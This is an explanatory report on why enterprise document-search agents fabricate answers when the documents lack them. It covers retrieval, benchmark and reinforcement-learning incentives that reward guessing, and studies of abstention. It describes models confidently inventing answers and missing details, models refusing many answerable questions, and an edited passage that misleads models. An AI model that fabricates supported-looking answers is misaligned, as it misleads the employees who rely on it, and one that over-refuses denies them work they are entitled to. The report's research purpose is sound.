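# Failure to abstain in enterprise document search: why AI agents invent answers that the documents do not contain

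## How a document-answering agent works and what it should do when the answer is missing

An enterprise document-search agent is software that answers employees' questions from a company's own files, such as policies, contracts, manuals and accounts. It is built around a large language model, a program that has learned to write fluent text from a very large body of examples. A search system fetches pieces of the company's documents for the model. The employee types a question in ordinary language and gets a short written answer, usually with links to the source documents.

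When the documents do not contain the answer, the agent should abstain, which means replying that they do not support one. Agents often fabricate a specific, confident answer instead and cite a real document on a related subject. In *Search Engines Never Say No*, Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran (2026) found that every agent they tested gave wrong answers to a large share of unanswerable questions. Part of the cause is that training and scoring tend to reward guessing, and part is how document search works.

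At a hypothetical company with offices in Germany and Poland, an employee asks the agent how long the Polish office must keep supplier audit files. The corpus, the collection of documents the agent may search, holds two documents on the subject: a retention schedule for Germany, which sets ten years, and a draft policy for the whole group, which proposes seven. Neither contains a rule for Poland. The agent answers "ten years" and cites the German schedule. The link works and the figure is on the page, but the schedule does not apply to the Polish office.

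### How a question becomes an answer

Document-answering agents usually use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a language model answers from passages that a search step has fetched. Leung, Belbahri and colleagues (2025), in *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*, built a version resembling those used in industry. Before anyone asks a question, their software cuts each document into passages of 128 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), with neighbouring passages overlapping by 25 tokens. A model then converts each passage into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar vectors. The software stores these vectors in an index.

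When a question arrives, the same model turns it into a vector. The retriever, the component that ranks passages, compares the question vector *q* with each passage vector *p* by their cosine similarity, *q·p* / (|*q*||*p*|), which equals 1 when the vectors point in the same direction. It returns the *k* highest-scoring passages. Leung and colleagues set *k* to 8 for their main dataset. A second model, the reranker, compares those eight with the question again and keeps five. The language model receives the five passages, the question, and an instruction to cite its sources and say when it does not know. It therefore works from at most 640 tokens of company text, roughly a page, however large the corpus is.

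Many systems also rank passages by keywords. BM25, a formula that *MITRA* (2026) used as a comparison for its physics research assistant, favours passages where the question's words appear often and gives rare words more weight. Keyword ranking can miss a passage that uses different words for the same thing, but vector search can still find it. In the Polish example, either method would rank the German schedule near the top because it matches the question in almost everything except the country. A document like this, on the right subject but without the requested fact, is a near-miss passage.

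Neither method checks whether a passage answers the question. Ranking only puts passages in order, so some passage always comes first. Microsoft's documentation page *Create a vector query in Azure AI Search* states that a vector query always returns *k* results (50 by default) if the index holds that many documents, even for a nonsensical question. A keyword search returns nothing only if the index lacks the words, and the words in a question about audit files will appear somewhere in most companies' documents. Chandradevan and colleagues note that a failed search looks exactly like a successful one.

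A search system can discard passages below a minimum score, but a suitable cut-off can be hard to set. Microsoft offers such a threshold as a preview feature, but advises against minimum scores when a query combines vector and keyword search, because the merged scores fall in a narrow and unstable range. Even pure vector scores can lie close together. In an example from Microsoft's documentation, a query about which Azure services support full text search returns Azure Search with a score of 0.800, Application Insights (a monitoring tool) with 0.789 and Media Services (a video product) with 0.787. A cut-off that kept Azure Search, the right product, and excluded Media Services would have to fall within a gap of less than 0.014.

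A search agent goes further than this single pass. It decides for itself what to search for, reads the results, and then searches again or answers. Suresh, Mak and colleagues (2026), in *AgenticRAG*, describe one that Microsoft built for company files. In each round the model can do one of the following:

- search the whole corpus, with up to five differently worded queries and up to ten results for each;
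- find a phrase inside one document;
- open a document and read up to 1,800 lines of it;
- write its answer, with citations.

If the model has not answered after 15 rounds, the software requires it to respond with whatever information it has. The model could still abstain at that point, but the loop has no separate exit for "not found".

Repeated searching helps a lot when the answer exists. On 150 questions about long financial filings, Suresh and colleagues report that their agent answered 92% correctly, compared with 24% for traditional RAG and 94% for a model given the right pages directly. All of those questions had answers in the filings, so the result doesn't show whether the agent abstains when the answer is missing. Repeated searching can also lead the agent off topic. *SoK* (2026), a survey of agentic RAG, describes how an agent that keeps rewording its query can drift away from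 what the user wanted to know. In the Polish example, an agent that dropped the word "Polish" from its query would get closer matches, but they would all be about Germany.

### Four reasons for a missing answer

An employee may get no answer because nobody wrote the fact down, the search did not retrieve it, the employee lacks permission to open the file that contains it, or the question rests on a false premise. These cases can look identical on the screen, but the agent should reply differently to each.

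Suppose first that nobody at the company ever wrote a retention rule for Poland. *Unanswerability Evaluation for Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Peng, Choubey and colleagues, 2024) calls this an "out-of-database" request, meaning one that fits the subject of the corpus but has no answer in it. The agent should abstain and tell the employee what it did find. It could reply that it found no retention period for the Polish office, that the nearest documents are a German schedule (ten years) and an unadopted group draft (seven years), and that neither settles the question. The employee then knows which related documents exist and can ask the records department about what is missing.

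Now suppose the corpus does contain a Polish schedule, but it is written in Polish and its title does not match the English query. This is a retrieval miss. *Beyond Retrieval Failure* (2026) separates two causes. Either no query the agent could have issued would have returned the passage, or a suitable query existed and the agent never tried it. The passage is missing from the agent's search record in both cases, so the record cannot distinguish them. The agent should search again with other words and in other languages. If that also fails, it should report what it tried, because the employee may know a better search term.

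Permissions create a gap in the search results that is harder to notice. According to Microsoft's documentation on access control, its search service builds a filter from the user's identity and removes every document the user isn't allowed to read. Microsoft's Copilot assistant also uses only company data that the user has permission to view. If the Polish schedule is in a restricted legal folder, a lawyer and a purchasing clerk can ask the same question and get different results, and nothing in the clerk's results shows that a document is missing.

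How much the agent should reveal about such a file is a matter of policy. Website owners have long faced the same choice. Mozilla's *403 Forbidden*, a reference page for web developers, notes that a server may send "not found" instead of "forbidden" if its owner does not want to acknowledge that something exists. A safe reply for the agent is that it searched only the files this user can open and that others may exist. Similarly, according to a notice from Microsoft (2026), Copilot now displays a standard message when a data-loss-prevention policy, a company rule that restricts the use of sensitive content, has blocked some material. The notice does not mention ordinary file permissions.

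Finally, the question may rest on a false assumption. Perhaps the Polish office keeps no supplier audit files because the German office conducts all the audits. "I found no retention period" would be accurate but would leave the employee believing that the files exist. Kaplan analysed this problem in *Indirect Responses to Loaded Questions* (1978) for systems that answered questions from databases. In one example, a user asks which students failed a course called CIS500 in spring 1977. The system returns an empty list, which suggests that no one failed, when the university did not offer the course that term.

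Kaplan proposed correcting the user's mistaken assumption instead of answering the literal question. When a query returned nothing, his program CO-OP tested its parts one by one (are there any students, any courses, any linguistics courses?) and reported the part that had no matches. Current systems can do this too, at least when the retrieved text reveals the mistake. In *MITRA*, a user asked how many Higgs bosons a particular search had discovered, and the assistant replied that the analysis was a search for dark matter.

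Often the agent cannot tell which of these situations it is in, which limits what it can claim. It can say "I found nothing" after any failed search, but "There is nothing" is a claim about the company, and it follows only if the corpus is complete and the search would have found the fact had it been there. Logicians call the first condition the closed-world assumption, meaning that whatever the records do not contain is false. The assumption is reasonable for a payroll table that lists every employee, but nothing guarantees that a shared drive full of policies, drafts and old presentations is complete. Sometimes a particular document justifies the stronger claim, such as an official register of all retention schedules that has no entry for Poland. Without such a document, the agent should say only that it found nothing and describe where it looked.

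### Correct answers, fabrications and refusals

What counts as a good reply depends on two things, what the agent wrote and what the corpus contains.

| The agent's reply | The corpus contains the answer | The corpus does not contain the answer |
|---|---|---|
| A specific answer that the documents support | Correct | Cannot occur |
| A specific answer that the documents do not support | Fabricated | Fabricated |
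| "The documents do not support an answer" | False refusal | Abstained, as it should |

In the bottom row, the same reply from an agent can be correct or a false refusal, and the passages given to the model may not show which. Leung and colleagues give the example of a question about which defendant, H. Price or G. Torres, received the longer sentence. The retriever had found the passage with Price's eight-year sentence, but the reranker dropped it. The model correctly said that the context did not mention Price's sentence, but wrongly concluded that Torres's four-year sentence was longer.

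The table also measures whether the retrieved documents support an answer, not whether it is true, so a supported, or grounded, answer can be false. If the corpus holds a Polish schedule that the company replaced last year, an agent that quotes it gives a grounded answer but misinforms the employee. An unsupported answer can also be true. If the Polish rule, wherever it is, also turns out to be ten years, the agent's answer is true by luck, but a reader who follows the citation still finds no support for it.

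Models can also answer correctly from what they learned in training. Chandradevan and colleagues took a Wikipedia index and removed the passages that answered each test question. Two recent models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, still answered about 37% of the questions correctly, although no passage they received contained the answer. The researchers scored these answers as correct, but under the table above they would count as fabrications because the documents did not support them. Training helps much less with questions about a company's internal documents, because Wikipedia is public, while a supplier audit schedule in an internal folder was almost certainly not in the training data.

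### Where the failure sits among other errors

Failure to abstain is one of many ways a RAG system can fail. A 2024 experience report, summarized in *Semantic Entanglement in Vector-Based Retrieval* (2026), identified seven failure points from three case studies, including "missing content". Leung and colleagues extended the idea to 16 error types, grouped by the stage that causes them: three from splitting the documents, three from retrieval, two from reranking and eight from writing the answer. They leave out faults in the corpus, so a missing Polish schedule would not count as an error in their scheme, but the agent's response to it would.

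The type closest to this report's subject is "Abstention Failure", in which the model answers although the corpus lacks the answer or the question is ambiguous. In the published example, a user asked how much a company called Green Fields raised through large-scale financing in December 2018. The retrieved passages covered 2018 but did not mention fundraising. The model replied that Green Fields "did not raise any funds" that month, when it should have said it could not answer. It treated the lack of information as evidence that no funds were raised. This kind of fabrication is easy to overlook because it contains no made-up figure, but an investor or auditor could rely on it just as much as on a false number.

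The same failure also appears in other categories of the taxonomy. When the model was asked where a retailer called Retail Emporium is publicly traded, it named the New York Stock Exchange because irrelevant passages mentioned New York. Leung and colleagues classify this error under reranking. When asked for another company's total liabilities, the model combined unrelated figures into a sum of $85 million, which they attribute to overreliance on its internal knowledge. The correct reply to both questions was "Unable to answer". Their label "Fabricated Content" applies only to questions that the corpus can answer.

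An automatic classifier sorted 832 errors from the English part of the main dataset and assigned only 6 to abstention failure. That count is a poor measure of how often the system failed to abstain, because the classifier first decided which stage caused each error and then chose a single main type. An invented answer that followed from irrelevant passages could easily be counted as another type. The classifier also matched the human annotators' choice of error type only 40% of the time.

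In the same study, the researchers changed how the system split its documents and passed more passages to the model, and total errors fell from 832 to 534. Nearly all of the improvement came from the search stages. By the classifier's labels, abstention failures went from 6 to 5, and cases of fabricated content rose from 34 to 53.

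## Why training and scoring reward a guess

Better search barely changed those counts, which suggests that the language model itself is part of the cause. Developers train language models in two stages. During pretraining, a model learns to predict the next word in a very large collection of text. During post-training, developers adjust it using example answers, preferences between answers, and tasks that software can grade. They compare versions of the model on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions.

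*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that pretraining produces some false statements even when the training text has no errors, and that developers' scoring then rewards models for guessing. Most of the team worked at OpenAI. A revised version, with added experiments on newer models, appeared in *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026).

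### What a guess is worth

Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability *p* of being right therefore has an expected score of *p*, while abstaining scores 0. Guessing never lowers a model's expected score, and raises it whenever the guess has any chance of being right.

Now suppose a wrong answer loses *k* points. The expected score of a guess becomes *p* − *k*(1 − *p*), while abstaining still scores 0. Answering is worthwhile only if *p* − *k*(1 − *p*) ≥ 0. Moving the terms in *p* to one side gives *p*(1 + *k*) ≥ *k*, so the model should answer only if *p* ≥ *k*/(*k* + 1).

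| Cost of a wrong answer (*k*) | Answer only if the chance of being right is at least | Expected score of a guess with a 20% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | +0.2 |
| 1 | 50% | −0.6 |
| 4 | 80% | −3.0 |
| 9 | 90% | −7.0 |

In the Polish example, if companies commonly use five retention periods and the agent picks one at random, it has a 20% chance of being right. The guess would earn an average of 0.2 points on an ordinary benchmark, but with *k* = 4 it would lose an average of three points (0.2 − 4 × 0.8). *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (Do Rosario, Younes and Pires, 2026) uses that penalty to score commercial document-search products. The 2025 paper by Kalai and colleagues lists a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, but the formula gives 3, as does the Nature version.

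Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten widely used benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". The exception was WildBench, where a language model grades each response from 1 to 10. Even there, they thought "I don't know" might score below a fair answer containing false claims.

The Nature version shows how much a model can gain by guessing. Four models answered SimpleQA, a benchmark of 4,326 short factual questions. Claude Opus 4.5 got 37% right when given only the questions, and 46% when also told that abstentions would earn nothing. Gemini 3 Pro, which rarely abstained even without that instruction, stayed at 71%. A developer that chose between versions of a model by accuracy alone would prefer the one that guesses. On the same benchmark, OpenAI's o4-mini scores slightly higher than GPT-5-mini, although o4-mini gets more than three quarters of the questions wrong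 and GPT-5-mini, which often abstains, makes far fewer errors.

The proof also covers RAG systems, because a guess still outscores an abstention when the search finds nothing useful. But it assumes that abstaining always earns zero. Some tests include unanswerable questions and give credit for recognising them. The best strategy on those tests is to compare the chance that a guess is right with the chance that the question has no answer. A document-search benchmark with enough unanswerable questions would therefore stop rewarding a model that always guesses.

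### Why pretraining produces false statements

The pretraining argument has nothing to do with benchmarks. It compares writing text with an easier task, which is to judge whether a given statement is valid. Imagine a test in which half the statements are true ones from the training text and half are false ones chosen at random. Any language model can take this test, because it assigns a probability to every possible statement. The test counts a statement as "judged valid" if the model gives it a probability above 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of plausible false statements. Kalai and colleagues prove that

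err ≥ 2 × err_valid − |*V*|/|*E*| − δ

Here err is the share of the model's output that is false, err_valid is its error rate on the test, and |*V*| is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, measures calibration as the difference between the total probability the model gives to statements above the cut-off and those statements' share of the training text. Pretraining tends to make δ small.

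Suppose, for example, that a tenth of the training text consists of true statements that the model fails to recognise, meaning those below the cut-off. A well-calibrated model must then put about a tenth of its own probability on statements below the cut-off. Few true statements fall there, and each gets only a tiny probability, so most of that tenth goes to false statements, which the model will sometimes write.

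Birthdays are a good example, since each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones, and no pattern helps a model choose between them. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, the theory predicts that a pretrained model will get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. This is because the number of facts that appear only once can be used to estimate how many others the text leaves out. Models rarely get national capitals wrong, which the text repeats many times.

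### How far the arguments reach private documents

The 20% figure from the birthday example does not directly apply to a company's retention rule for Poland, which never appears in the training text. The figure applies to questions drawn from the same source as the training data, and a company's internal files are a different source. Kalai and colleagues expect even higher error rates when the sources differ, but their theorem gives no figure for that case.

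The theory's older form fits private documents even less well. *Innovation* (2026) explains that in Kalai and Vempala's original 2024 framework, a fact is a statement that belongs to the source of the training documents. A model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates if it produces anything absent from Wikipedia. By that definition, an agent that correctly quoted a company's own contract would be hallucinating.

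Answering from documents is also a different task from recalling a birthday. The agent is given passages and must judge whether they contain the Polish rule. A model can learn patterns for this, such as whether the country and year match, and the theory predicts few errors where a good model can learn the patterns. The pretraining argument therefore helps explain why the model produces a plausible "ten years" when it has no better answer, but not why it overlooks the word "Germany" at the top of the schedule.

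A finished product can avoid fabrication without contradicting the theorem. For example, a program that answers a fixed list of questions and otherwise replies "I don't know" never makes anything up. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the research for general readers, also says that models can abstain when uncertain.

The scoring argument applies better to enterprise search, because it doesn't depend on what the model knows. But nobody scores the answer when an employee asks about Polish audit files, so the agent can only repeat behaviour that earned points during development. Its guesses will succeed less often than on public benchmarks, because the model's memory is little help with questions about private documents.

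### Search agents paid only for the right answer

Scoring affects a search agent most directly when developers train it by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, and the training software strengthens whatever behaviour earned a reward. *To Answer or to Abstain* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which the agent searches, reads and answers, then receives a reward of 1 if its answer matches the reference answer and 0 otherwise.

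The training method runs several attempts at the same question and compares their rewards. Say an agent makes eight attempts at a question it cannot answer from its searches. It guesses wrongly four times, abstains three times and makes one lucky guess. Wrong guesses and abstentions both earn 0, so training strengthens the lucky guess and weakens the other seven attempts equally. If no guess succeeds, all eight attempts earn 0 and training favours none of them.

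Zhang and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, in this way on questions that require facts from several Wikipedia pages. The trained model answered 47% of test questions correctly, abstained on 0.5% and got the rest wrong. A second version, which was first trained on 5,000 worked examples from a stronger model, answered 54% correctly and abstained on 0.2%.

These results show that the usual reward fails to teach a model to abstain. They don't show that it makes a model stop abstaining, because the second version never abstained even before reinforcement learning began. In a related run, however, giving 0.2 points for each abstention raised the abstention rate from about 1% to 24% and cut wrong answers from 44% to 27%, although correct answers also fell from 55% to 49%.

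### AbstentionBench

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets containing more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Some have no known answer or rest on a false premise. Others leave out a necessary detail, such as a question that asks how much of a drug to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram without stating the dog's weight. For three of the datasets, the researchers deleted necessary background from maths and science problems. Another language model judged whether each response abstained, and its verdicts matched human labels for 88% of a sample.

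No model abstained reliably across all the datasets, and model size made almost no difference. Versions of Meta's Llama with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) abstained about equally often.

Reasoning models write out a long chain of working before they answer. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two of them, DeepSeek R1 Distill and s1.1, with the ordinary models they were built from. In the NeurIPS 2025 version of their paper, they report that reasoning training reduced abstention by 24% on average. Abstention fell even in maths and science, where reasoning models are strongest. When a question lacked a necessary detail, the models often made one up and then solved the problem. Allowing s1.1 to reason for longer made it more accurate on answerable questions, but its abstention rate stayed level or fell.

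Both of these reasoning models learned by imitating worked solutions, not directly from rewards, so the 24% is not direct evidence of what rewarding only right answers does. Tülu 3, an open model whose developers released a copy after each stage of post-training, allows a cleaner test. Abstention generally improved while the model learned from example answers and then from preferences between answers. As the scoring argument predicts, it got worse in the last stage, when reinforcement learning rewarded answers that software could verify.

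The example answers used in training may be another cause. Tülu 3's abstention on questions whose accompanying text lacked a key detail dropped sharply in the first stage of training, when the model was only learning to imitate such answers. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that the examples included too few questions of this kind. These questions are the closest in AbstentionBench to a near-miss passage in document search.

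### Scores of newer models

The models in AbstentionBench date from 2024 and early 2025. The Nature experiments on SimpleQA used newer models, and the published scores are enough to calculate how often each one was right, was wrong or abstained. Accuracy is the share of correct answers. With a penalty of 1 per wrong answer, the score is the correct share minus the wrong share, so accuracy minus this score is the wrong share.

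The table also includes a second condition, in which the researchers had each model answer twice and abstain if the two answers disagreed.

| Model | Normal use: correct / wrong / abstained | Two answers must agree: correct / wrong / abstained |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% / 28% / 1% | 61% / 9% / 30% |
| GPT-5 | 49% / 44% / 7% | 42% / 14% / 44% |
| Grok 4 | 49% / 47% / 4% | 36% / 15% / 49% |
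| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% / 30% / 33% | 34% / 20% / 46% |

In normal use, three of the four models answered nearly everything. Claude Opus 4.5 abstained on about half the questions it did not get right. All of these questions have answers, and none came with company documents, so the percentages don't measure how often models fabricate answers in document search. They show that models of the same generation can differ greatly in how readily they abstain.

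Models from 2026 appear to differ just as much. The blog Live in the Future lists hallucination rates of 86% for GPT-5.5, 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 36% for Claude Opus 4.7 on AA-Omniscience, another factual test. It also lists 57% accuracy for GPT-5.5, so the 86% must be a share of only the questions that the model did not answer correctly.

### Does scoring cause the guessing?

Kalai and colleagues prove that guessing raises a benchmark score, but not that benchmarks made any particular model guess. Any such effect would come through developers' choices of data, training methods and versions to release, and outsiders can see little of those choices. Vempala, who co-wrote the paper, goes further in a talk of the same title, *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. According to the talk's published summary, post-training destroys a model's calibration by penalising "I don't know" as heavily as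 an error.

The 2025 paper reproduces a chart in which GPT-4's confidence matched its accuracy closely before reinforcement learning and less closely afterwards. But the chart covers multiple-choice questions whose only options were A, B, C and D, so it cannot show that penalties for abstaining caused the change. The experiments with Tülu 3 and with Zhang and colleagues' search agents provide better evidence, because researchers could see what changed between one version and the next.

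Another possible cause, which doesn't depend on benchmarks, is training on human preferences. In *Jev模型创始人：GPT为什么“不知道也要硬答”？*, a video from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, Diogo Almeida suggests that such training favours answers that sound right over admissions of ignorance. Almeida co-authored the paper that introduced InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The explanation is plausible, but the preference stage of Tülu 3's training mostly increased abstention.

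Researchers at the AI company Anthropic found a different mechanism inside one of its models, according to Naru News' *If AI doesn't know, why won't it just say “I don't know”?* (2026). A circuit that produces "I don't know" was on by default, and familiar names switched it off. The model sometimes made up an answer when it recognized a name but did not know the requested fact. Near-miss passages might have a similar effect because they contain the right names, but the finding concerned names in questions, not in retrieved documents.

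Researchers also disagree about whether models can detect that an answer is missing. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models internally register whether a problem is solvable, but their answers don't reflect this. Kirichenko and colleagues likewise saw expressions of doubt in models' working followed by definite answers, yet they conclude that models lack a basic ability to reason about uncertainty. Better rewards could fix much of the problem if models can already detect missing answers; otherwise, models also need to learn to reason about uncertainty.

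### Have developers changed, and would users accept it?

Developers have begun to discourage guessing. OpenAI's published guidelines rank a correct answer first, no answer second and a wrong answer last, and GPT-5-mini abstains far more than o4-mini did. Some newer evaluations subtract a point for each error. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that hallucination rates have fallen substantially since the early models, but they object that most headline benchmarks still score an abstention as a failure.

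They expect this to slow the adoption of remedies, and the table above shows why. Requiring two matching answers lowered accuracy for all four models, so each would drop on an ordinary leaderboard. The tradeoff looks much better for someone relying on the answers. GPT-5 gave correct answers 7 percentage points less often and wrong answers 30 points less often, which is worthwhile if the harm from a wrong answer is more than about a quarter of the benefit from a correct one. For Gemini 3 Pro, the harm would have to be more than about half the benefit.

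The experiment did not involve users, so it is harder to say whether they would put up with an assistant that abstains on 44% of questions. Their tolerance presumably depends on the question. Kalai and colleagues contrast a made-up expansion of an acronym, which does little harm, with a made-up capacity limit for a lift. They propose stating the penalty for a wrong answer in the question, but concede that people rarely specify how sure they want a model to be.

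A company could set that threshold for its staff, perhaps 90% for retention periods and much lower for finding the name of a form. The agent would still have to judge its own chances of being right correctly. The four models abstained more often when told that abstaining would earn 75% or 90% of the credit for a correct answer, equivalent to penalties of 3 and 9 for a wrong one. But all four still scored below zero on the penalty scale, so they would have done better by never answering.

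## Experiments on passages that look relevant but lack the answer

When a document-answering agent guesses, it is usually working from passages that look relevant but lack the answer. To test how these passages affect a model, researchers give it a question and a fixed set of passages, let it answer once without searching again, and then repeat the question with different passages.

When an experiment changes only the passages, any change in the answer must come from them, so these experiments are good evidence about causes, but weak evidence about how often employees receive fabricated answers, because the researchers decide how many questions are unanswerable. Suppose a model fabricates an answer to 40% of questions whose passages lack one. If 5% of employees' questions are like this, the model fabricates answers to 2% of all questions, and if 30% are, it fabricates answers to 12%. The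 experiments estimate only the 40%, so a company would have to measure how many of its own employees' questions retrieve passages that lack the answer.

### Sorting passages by whether they suffice

A model can give a wrong answer because the passages lacked the necessary information or because it failed to use that information. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a study done largely at Google, separates the two cases. A set of passages is sufficient if the question has a plausible answer given the information in them, and insufficient if they are incomplete, inconclusive or contradictory.

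One can apply this label without knowing the right answer. In the Polish example, the German schedule is insufficient because it sets no period for Poland. A Polish schedule that the company replaced last year would be sufficient, even though its answer is out of date. Text can also be sufficient when the answer requires combining facts. For example, "Bob's mother is Alice" and "all of Alice's children were born in New York" are together enough to establish where Bob was born, but "Bob's mother was born in New York" is not.

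Joren and colleagues used a language model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, to apply the labels. They instructed it to list the smaller questions that lead to an answer, answer each one from the passages, and then choose a label. Its labels matched human labels on 93% of 115 difficult examples. A simpler method, checking whether the right answer appears in the passages, matched on 81% and requires knowing the answer in advance.

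The table shows how five models did on those 115 examples, split by the human labels.

| Model | Sufficient passages: correct / wrong / abstained | Insufficient passages: correct / wrong / abstained |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 84% / 14% / 2% | 10% / 40% / 50% |
| GPT-4o | 83% / 13% / 5% | 23% / 15% / 62% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86% / 3% / 11% | 10% / 37% / 54% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 78% / 18% / 5% | 8% / 19% / 73% |
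| Gemma 2 27B | 71% / 25% / 3% | 10% / 35% / 56% |

When the passages were insufficient, every model abstained on at least half of the 52 questions but answered 8 to 21 of them incorrectly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was wrong on only 3% of questions when the passages were sufficient and on 37% when they were not. A company that tested it only on answerable questions would have seen almost none of its errors. The sample is too small to rank the models, since each question accounts for about two percentage points.

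The study is best known for finding that models abstain less when they receive passages. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's abstention rate fell from 84% without passages to 52% with them, GPT-4o's from 34% to 31%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's from 100% to 19%. Joren and colleagues suggest that any text on the subject makes a model more confident.

Some of that drop is desirable, however. Gemini's 100% comes from FreshQA, a set of questions about changing facts, where 77% of the passage sets were sufficient and the model should have answered in those cases. On a set of multi-step questions, passages cut abstentions by one small model, Mistral 7B, from 30% to 12%, but its correct answers rose from 7% to 29% and its wrong answers fell slightly, from 64% to 59%. The results split by label are therefore better evidence of a problem than the overall fall in abstention. Joren and colleagues also used the labels to help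 decide when a model should answer, a remedy discussed later with the others.

### Damaging the passages on purpose

The models in that study date from 2024. In *RefusalBench*, Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) tested more than 30 models, including Claude 4 Opus, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1 from 2025. They began with 100 questions that all the leading models in the study had answered correctly from a Wikipedia passage. Language models then added defects to each question or its passage by following 176 sets of written instructions, which cover six types of defect at three strengths. A competent model should ignore a weak defect and answer the question. At medium and high strength, it should refuse and name the defect.

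The researchers kept a damaged question only if every checking model approved it. A human expert then accepted 93% of a sample. The researchers built a second set in the same way from questions that come with several documents, and the expert accepted 88% of a sample from that set.

Claude 4 Sonnet did best on the single-document set, refusing correctly 73% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did best on the multi-document set, with 47%. These scores understate how well the models abstained, because a refusal counts only if it names the right defect. When a single document lacked the necessary level of detail, for example, models declined to answer 94% of the time but gave the right reason only 8% of the time. They usually said that information was missing, which would be good enough for most employees.

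The share of defective questions that models answered anyway is more useful here. The table gives the average across models.

| Defect | Example | Answered anyway, one document | Answered anyway, several documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing information | The text never names the chief executive | 12% | 57% |
| Wrong level of detail | A city's average income, from two people's salaries | 6% | 53% |
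| Contradiction | Revenue is both $10 million and $12 million | 12% | 44% |
| Request for an opinion | Which painting is more beautiful, from their dimensions | 10% | 33% |
| Ambiguity | "The company" could be either of two companies | 50% | 32% |
| False premise | A question about a "Mars division" that does not exist | 4% | 12% |

Missing information is the defect closest to the Polish example, and for that defect the two sets differ by about 45 percentage points. Enterprise agents nearly always read several passages, so the 57% figure is closer to their situation. Muhamed and colleagues found cases in which irrelevant passages obscured the relevant one. In one case, a passage about a "charging foul" in sport interfered with a question about credit charges. But the two sets also differ in their questions and sources, so the number of documents may not explain the whole gap.

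Models also refused too often. On average, they refused 34% of the answerable single-document questions and 46% of the answerable multi-document ones. GPT-4o answered only 4% of the single-document questions it should have refused, but it also refused more than 60% of the answerable ones.

Larger models were not reliably better at refusing, even when they were better at answering. In Alibaba's Qwen 1.5 family, answer accuracy rose from 13% to 56% between the 4-billion- and 7-billion-parameter versions, while refusal accuracy stayed below 17% at every size up to 72 billion. In Meta's Llama 3.1 family, the 70-billion-parameter version refused correctly about three times as often as the 8-billion version but answered slightly less accurately. Up to 4,096 extra tokens of reasoning raised Claude 4 Sonnet's refusal accuracy by less than one percentage point.

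Muhamed and colleagues conclude that refusal is a separate skill and that developers can train it, but the evidence for the second claim is weaker. In OLMo 2, an open model family, training on human preferences raised refusal accuracy by an average of 2.8 points over training on example answers alone, and nearly all of that gain came from one model size.

Some newer small models abstain much more reliably on a simpler task. In *Show Your Work*, Nandula (2026) gave ten open models three pages from a US company's financial filings and asked for one figure, with the page number and an exact quotation as evidence. For 125 of the questions, none of the pages contained the figure. Each model replied "not found" to between 78% and 100% of these questions, and the overall rate was 93%.

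The task makes abstaining easy, since "not found" is one of the permitted answers and the model must quote a line that contains its figure. A model can also score high despite reading poorly. OLMo-3-7B replied "not found" to 97% of the unanswerable questions but got only 17% of the answerable ones right with valid evidence. In 73 of the 82 cases where a model did not say "not found", it gave a number and a genuine quotation containing it, the same error as "ten years" in the Polish example.

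### When a passage offers a rival answer

An insufficient passage can lack the needed fact entirely, or it can contain a different fact that looks like the answer, as the German schedule does. *MisleadQA* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) tested the second kind with 959 multiple-choice questions, each about a particular year, place or entity. A question might ask for California's minimum wage on 1 January 2015 when the passage gives only the 2016 figure. The passage is accurate and states its year. The options are the right answer, the value from the passage, two other values and "insufficient information".

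The researchers gave these to six open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. To isolate the effect of the passage, they looked only at questions that each model had answered correctly without one. After reading the near-miss passage, the models switched to its answer 29% of the time, kept the right answer 57% of the time and abstained 12% of the time. OLMo-2-13B switched on 73% of its questions, while the other five models averaged 21%.

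Those 57% depended on knowledge from training. A model has no such knowledge of a company's Polish retention rule, so with private documents it would have to abstain or give a wrong answer in those cases, and the experiment can't show which. The type of mismatch also seemed to matter. Models took the wrong answer in 74% of cases when the passage described a different entity with the same name, but in only 8% in one group of questions where it described a different place. The groups came from different sources, which may explain part of the gap. The result still suggests a risk for companies whose records contain two suppliers or projects with the same name.

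*Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (Setiawan, 2026) seems at first to contradict this. Setiawan gave three small models (3.8 to 8 billion parameters) five highly ranked search passages that did not contain the answer. When prompted to abstain if the passages were inadequate, the models answered at most 1% of the questions.

Setiawan then replaced one of the five passages with one edited to support a wrong answer. For the question of who sang "I'm gonna run away from you", for example, the edit changed "Tami Lynn" to "Anne Archer". The models answered 42% of the questions despite the same instruction, and 63% of those answers repeated the planted error. Without the instruction, they answered 58%. When asked to reason about the passages first, they still answered 38%.

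Setiawan sets a demanding standard by counting every answer to an edited passage as a failure. The passage gives a clear answer, no accompanying text contradicts it, and the models could answer only 12% of these questions correctly from memory. An answer copied from the edited passage is false but still grounded in the text. The 42% therefore measures how easily a forged or mistaken document can mislead a small model, and is weak evidence of how often a model invents an answer.

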